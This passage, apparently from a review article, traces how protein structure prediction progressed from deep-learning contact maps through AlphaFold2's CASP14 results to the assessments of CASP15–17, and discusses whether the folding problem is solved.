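The next advance was to treat contact prediction like image recognition. A contact map is a square grid with one cell for each pair of residues, and real maps contain regular patterns, such as the line of contacts between two neighbouring strands of a sheet. Earlier learning methods predicted each pair separately. The deep network in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (2017) predicts the whole map at once, so evidence from surrounding pairs can strengthen a weak signal for one pair.

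*Analysis of several key factors influencing deep learning-based inter-residue contact prediction* shows how much deep learning added on 108 domains from CASP13, held in 2018. For residues 12 to 23 places apart, the coupling method CCMpred got 38% of its most confident predictions right, while a deep network using alignments from the same pipeline got 64%. The best network tested reached 71% on long-range contacts. For a protein of 100 residues, that is 14 correct contacts out of 20, about the number needed according to the old estimate.

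Predictors also found more sequences. In *Prediction of interresidue contacts with DeepMetaPSICOV in CASP13* (2019), Kandathil, Greener and Jones added metagenomic sequences to their alignments. These come from DNA that researchers extract in bulk from environments such as soil or seawater, and they can supply relatives for proteins that otherwise have few. By CASP13, the best precision for long-range contacts had risen to 74.4%.

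DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold, the predecessor of AlphaFold2. For each pair of residues, AlphaFold's network predicted the probability that their distance fell in each of many narrow ranges. This is far more informative than predicting only whether they touch, because pairs 12 and 40 ångströms apart both count as "no contact" in a contact map.

*Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* describes the network as a stack of 220 blocks with 21 million parameters, trained on roughly 29,000 proteins. It processed the grid of residue pairs in 64 by 64 squares. Each block combined information from cells one, two, four or eight steps apart, so that evidence could spread across the square. The network also predicted the backbone angles, which gave a rough initial structure. The program then adjusted that structure to fit the predicted distances.

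AlphaFold had the best results of any group on template-free targets. DeepMind measured its accuracy by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and exceeds 0.5 when a model has the right overall fold. AlphaFold scored at least 0.7 on 24 of 43 template-free domains, and the next best method did so on 14. According to the Prediction Center, the best template-free models across all groups averaged a GDT_TS of 65.7, up from 52.9 in 2016.

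## How does CASP14 compare with the 2005 baseline?

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold2's models had a median GDT_TS of 92.4, just above the organisers' completion threshold of 90. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, by DeepMind's team (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), reports that 58 of 92 domains scored above 90 and 87 scored above 70, counting the best of the team's five models for each domain. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives a median of 87 for template-free targets. The first AlphaFold had reached 58.9 two years earlier.

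AlphaFold2 was far more accurate than any other group's method at CASP14. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold2 and 2.8 for the next best method, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. The gap was widest on hard targets. In a comparison of six methods in *Protein Structure Prediction*, AlphaFold2 had an average TM-score of 0.95 on the easiest targets, and the best of the other methods had 0.85. On template-free targets, the averages were 0.84 and 0.61.

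The organisers' summary, by Kryshtafovych and colleagues, uses the best model that any group submitted for each target. They found that about two-thirds of 96 units (domains, or whole proteins assessed as one unit) scored above 90. Among the template-free units, about 30% scored above 90 and 75% scored at least 80. The trend line fell only from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. These figures differ little from AlphaFold2's own, because other groups beat it on only four targets.

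The assessors saw the models before they knew who had made them. At a meeting in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated". Lupas and colleagues could check this because they had a membrane receptor whose structure they had been unable to solve for almost ten years. They had X-ray data but lacked the phases. They entered the receptor as target T1100, and AlphaFold2's model, which scored about 80, readily supplied the phases. McCoy, Sammito and Read (2022), in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, later tried using AlphaFold2's models to phase 34 crystal structures from the round. They solved 31 of them and part of two more.

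### How AlphaFold2 works

The first AlphaFold predicted distances between residues and then adjusted a model to fit them. AlphaFold2 does both jobs in one network, which DeepMind trained to get the final coordinates right. It works in four steps:

1. Search programs collect related sequences and align them with the target. They also pass on a few templates, if they find any.
2. The network fills in two tables. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue, and the other has a cell for each pair of residues. Each of 48 successive blocks updates both tables, using each to correct the other.
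3. A second part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. It treats every residue as a separate rigid piece, starts them all at the same point, and moves and turns them into place. It also works out the angles of the side chains.
4. The result goes back into the network, which repeats steps 2 and 3. There are four passes in all.

Earlier methods extracted correlations from the aligned sequences once, at the start. In AlphaFold2, a provisional estimate of the structure can change which sequences and positions get the most weight in the next block. Lupas and colleagues think this is why AlphaFold2 did so well on proteins with few full-length relatives.

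The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist. For any three residues $i$, $j$ and $k$, the distances between them must satisfy

$$d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}$$

If residue 20 is 6 ångströms from residue 50, and residue 50 is 6 ångströms from residue 75, then residues 20 and 75 cannot be 30 ångströms apart. Methods that predicted each distance mostly separately could produce such contradictions, which another program had to resolve. AlphaFold2 updates its information about each pair of residues using the other two sides of every triangle that pair belongs to. This makes consistent distances much easier to learn, though it does not guarantee them.

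Jumper and colleagues extracted an intermediate structure after every block, 192 in total, to see what the repeated passes did. For LmrP, a transporter protein, both domains were right within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small coronavirus protein, the network kept rearranging the structure almost to the end.

The network also estimates the accuracy of its predicted structure at each residue. It learns to do this during training, when its predictions can be compared with the true structures.

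### The obstacles of 2005, one by one

| Obstacle | State in 2004 | State in 2020 | What AlphaFold2 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | No general improvement on the copied template | Median backbone error of about 1 ångström | Adjusts the whole model over repeated passes |
| Distant alignment | Frequent errors, though fewer than in 1994 | Mean TM-score of 0.91 on hard template-based targets | Relies mainly on related sequences and treats templates as optional |
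| Template-free accuracy | Nearly the right fold for some small proteins | Median GDT_TS of 87 | Uses the same procedure as for any other target |
| Regions missing from the template | Up to 40% of a mid-difficulty target | Only slightly lower scores when there is no template at all | Predicts the whole chain at once |
| Large proteins | Generally very poor models | Domains averaging 85 in a chain of 2,180 residues | Trains on longer segments |
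| Choosing the best model | No reliable method | First choice within one point of the best, on average | Ranks models by its own accuracy estimates |

LmrP, target T1024, shows how little AlphaFold2 depended on templates. This protein switches between two shapes, one open to the inside of the cell and one to the outside. The five initial models all had the same shape, so DeepMind's team supplied only templates with the other one. These templates had little effect when the network also had 5,702 aligned sequences. The models followed the templates only when the team removed the sequences. The team then put 30 sequences back, and one of the resulting models was the closest to the experimental structure of all those submitted.

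Predictors no longer had to match the target residue by residue to one distant template, but AlphaFold2 still needed enough related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially with fewer than about 30 sequences and improved only slightly with more than about 100. For ORF8, the first search found 19, and the network gave its prediction a low confidence score. The team added five sequences from another database and ran a modified network many times. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the best model scored 87.

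The team also had to intervene on large proteins. Target T1044, an RNA polymerase, was far longer than the 256-residue segments used in training, and the network left one of the protein's domains almost completely unfolded. Predicting that domain alone went even worse, scoring 16.6, because a search with such a short sequence found few related sequences. The team instead searched with the full chain and kept only the domain's part of the alignment, which raised the score to 76.2. They then fed several domains predicted this way back to the network as artificial templates for the whole protein.

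The team also retrained the network on segments of 384 residues during the round, and it then handled T1044 about equally well without help. They have tested this version on proteins of up to 2,700 residues, but expect it to fail on much longer ones such as titin.

Choosing among models mattered less than it had in 2005, because AlphaFold2's five models were usually so similar that a wrong choice lowered the score very little. The five models averaged 87.3, the first-ranked ones 88.0 and the best of each five 88.8. Jumper and colleagues say that their ranking achieved 86% of the possible gain. By their own averages, it achieved a little under half, because they divided the gain by what was left to gain rather than by the total.

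Judging models from other programs was still difficult. The best judging methods entered at CASP14 typically picked a model about 10 points below the best available. In a related exercise on coronavirus proteins, AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate for the two structures that experimenters later solved, but only one judging method had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one target. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* reports that AlphaFold2 ranked other groups' CASP14 models better than any of the methods entered, without using related sequences.

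### Was atomic refinement the key?

The 2005 view was that further gains in accuracy would come from moving a model's atoms towards lower energy. AlphaFold2 includes a similar step after the network has finished, in which a standard physics program adjusts the atoms to reduce their computed energy while restraints hold them close to where the network put them. Jumper and colleagues found that this did not improve GDT_TS or a second accuracy measure. It only repaired faulty bonds and atoms that were too close together.

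The restraints limited what this step could do, so the result does not rule out gains from a freer physical refinement. But CASP14 also tested refinement separately, and only four methods improved the starting models on average. No method improved much more than half of the models, and none brought a model close to the accuracy that AlphaFold2 reached directly. CASP had introduced the refinement category on the assumption that atomic accuracy would require physics, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded was apparently "incorrect".

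The 2005 review was right that accurate models need correct atomic detail, but less right about how to get it. AlphaFold2 gets much of its accuracy by improving a rough structure step by step. It learned how to make those adjustments from known structures instead of calculating the forces between atoms. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs related sequences mainly to find roughly the right shape, and can make the fine adjustments without them.

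AlphaFold2 also avoids the difficulty of searching through possible structures, which Baker's group had identified as the problem in 2005. Kryshtafovych and colleagues still thought in 2021 that energy functions could be used to identify the correct structure, but that energy barriers kept refinement programs from reaching it. AlphaFold2 does not have to keep the chain connected while it moves the residues, so it can move all parts at once, unlike a simulation that has to respect every bond and collision.

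### The test of 90 after CASP14

By CASP15 in 2022, separating targets with templates from those without was no longer useful. In *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023) judged all single chains together for the first time. No group stood out, and most of the leading ones used AlphaFold2 in some form. The best scores rose slightly in CASP15 and hardly at all in CASP16 in 2024, even though DeepMind had just released AlphaFold3 as a web server.

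Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, attribute this plateau to experimental error. They argue that for most proteins, a model cannot agree with the experimental structure any better than it already does. Yet they also mention 21 units whose best score was below 90. They do not say which round these units come from, but it must be CASP16 alone, because CASP14 by itself had about 32 such units. Their analysis included 54 units from CASP16, so 33 of them, or 61%, reached 90.

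That share is no higher than in 2020 and is not "almost all". The comparison slightly understates the CASP16 results, because 42 of the units were complete proteins. It also overstates how well individual methods performed, because it uses the best model from any group, and no single group was best throughout.

There is good evidence that experimental error explains some of the shortfall. In CASP14, models agreed less well with X-ray structures based on poorer data, and less well still with structures from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. An assessor examined 105 residues in seven targets where the best models disagreed with the crystal structure, and 64 of them lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. The most striking case was T1029, a structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures molecules in solution. AlphaFold2 scored very badly on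 it, but when other researchers reanalysed the NMR data, their new structure agreed with AlphaFold2's model at a GDT_TS of 89.

But poor data and difficult proteins tend to occur together, and the organisers could not fully separate their effects. The 21 units are a particular problem for the organisers' explanation because 18 of them come from targets of at least 500 residues. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that GDT_TS penalises large structures heavily. If the angle at a hinge is wrong by 2 degrees, a residue 60 ångströms away is about 2 ångströms out of place, even if everything around it is perfect. Some of the low scores may reflect such small errors, or hinges that are flexible in the real protein.

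Others were plain mistakes. Yuan and colleagues found no protein for which every group had missed the overall fold, but they list several kinds of local error:

- Most groups predicted long, straight helices in two small domains where the real ones were slightly bent.
- The programs were insensitive to truncation. Target T1207 was a piece of a viral protein whose cut end folded back to form part of a sheet, and very few models showed this.
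- A loop in a bacterial defence protein took its shape from a binding partner, so groups that did not model the whole complex correctly got it wrong.

CASP16 also gave groups about 8,000 ready-made models for many of the targets and asked them to find the best. AlphaFold2's accuracy estimates did this well, with a typical loss of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best independent methods had a loss of about 0.05. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless call model ranking a persistent weakness of most groups. Similarly, Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that general-purpose coding agents could predict structures reasonably well with access to databases, but chose between their own attempts barely better than at random.

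### Is the problem solved?

Moult announced at the end of the CASP14 conference that the structure prediction problem was solved for single protein chains. In print, the organisers limited the claim to "single, ordered, proteins", which excludes proteins without a fixed structure. Three objections followed.

One objection is that AlphaFold2 uses related sequences, while a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues answered that among the template-free targets of CASP14, accuracy did not fall as the number of related sequences fell. That sample is small, and in DeepMind's larger test accuracy dropped when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, although some models made from a single sequence were highly accurate. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* still advises caution with proteins that have no detectable relatives.

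Another objection is that predicting a protein's final structure does not explain how the chain folds into it. Bouatta and colleagues separate the practical task of prediction from the scientific questions of what physical forces drive folding and how a protein finds its structure so quickly. They compare AlphaFold2 to a powerful new experimental technique. X-ray crystallography also reveals a protein's structure without explaining how it folded.

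The organisers replied that the puzzle about speed arises because Levinthal's calculation wrongly assumes a blind search. Free energy falls as a protein folds, which guides it towards the right structure. They added that many artificial proteins fold properly although nobody designed a folding route for them. This is a good argument that proteins don't need a special pathway, but neither it nor AlphaFold2 shows which route a particular protein takes.

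The third objection is that the network learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which is often but not always the structure of lowest energy. Jumper and colleagues say they trained it to do this. In several CASP14 targets, it correctly modelled the sites where zinc or haem binds, although neither was part of the calculation. A physical simulation without the zinc would not be expected to arrange the residues that way.

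Lupas and colleagues regard the objections about understanding and related sequences as a matter of "semantics". That seems right for Moult's claim, since CASP had always tested structures, not explanations. It is less fair to people who use "the protein folding problem" in its older, broader sense, to mean the physics of folding. Lupas and colleagues themselves call AlphaFold2 a first step towards predicting how proteins move, change shape and recognise their partners.

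### Beyond single proteins

Much of CASP now addresses problems outside Moult's three challenges. Models of protein complexes improved greatly in 2022, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* still calls the problem unsolved. More than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to their targets, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. For RNA, deep learning was no better than older methods in 2024, and both did very poorly without a template. Proteins and other molecules that take several shapes were also difficult. Of ten such targets, the assessors counted five partial successes, and only one of these included an accurate model of a previously unknown shape.

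For CASP17 in 2026, the organisers still sought large proteins and proteins with few known relatives, two of the old difficulties in single-protein prediction. The conference opened in Rome on 30 November, and the first published results come from one of the winners. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in single-protein prediction and in several categories for complexes. The team's system gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their models. Mao and Yang give only rankings, so we cannot tell from their report whether scores for large proteins have come any closer to 90.
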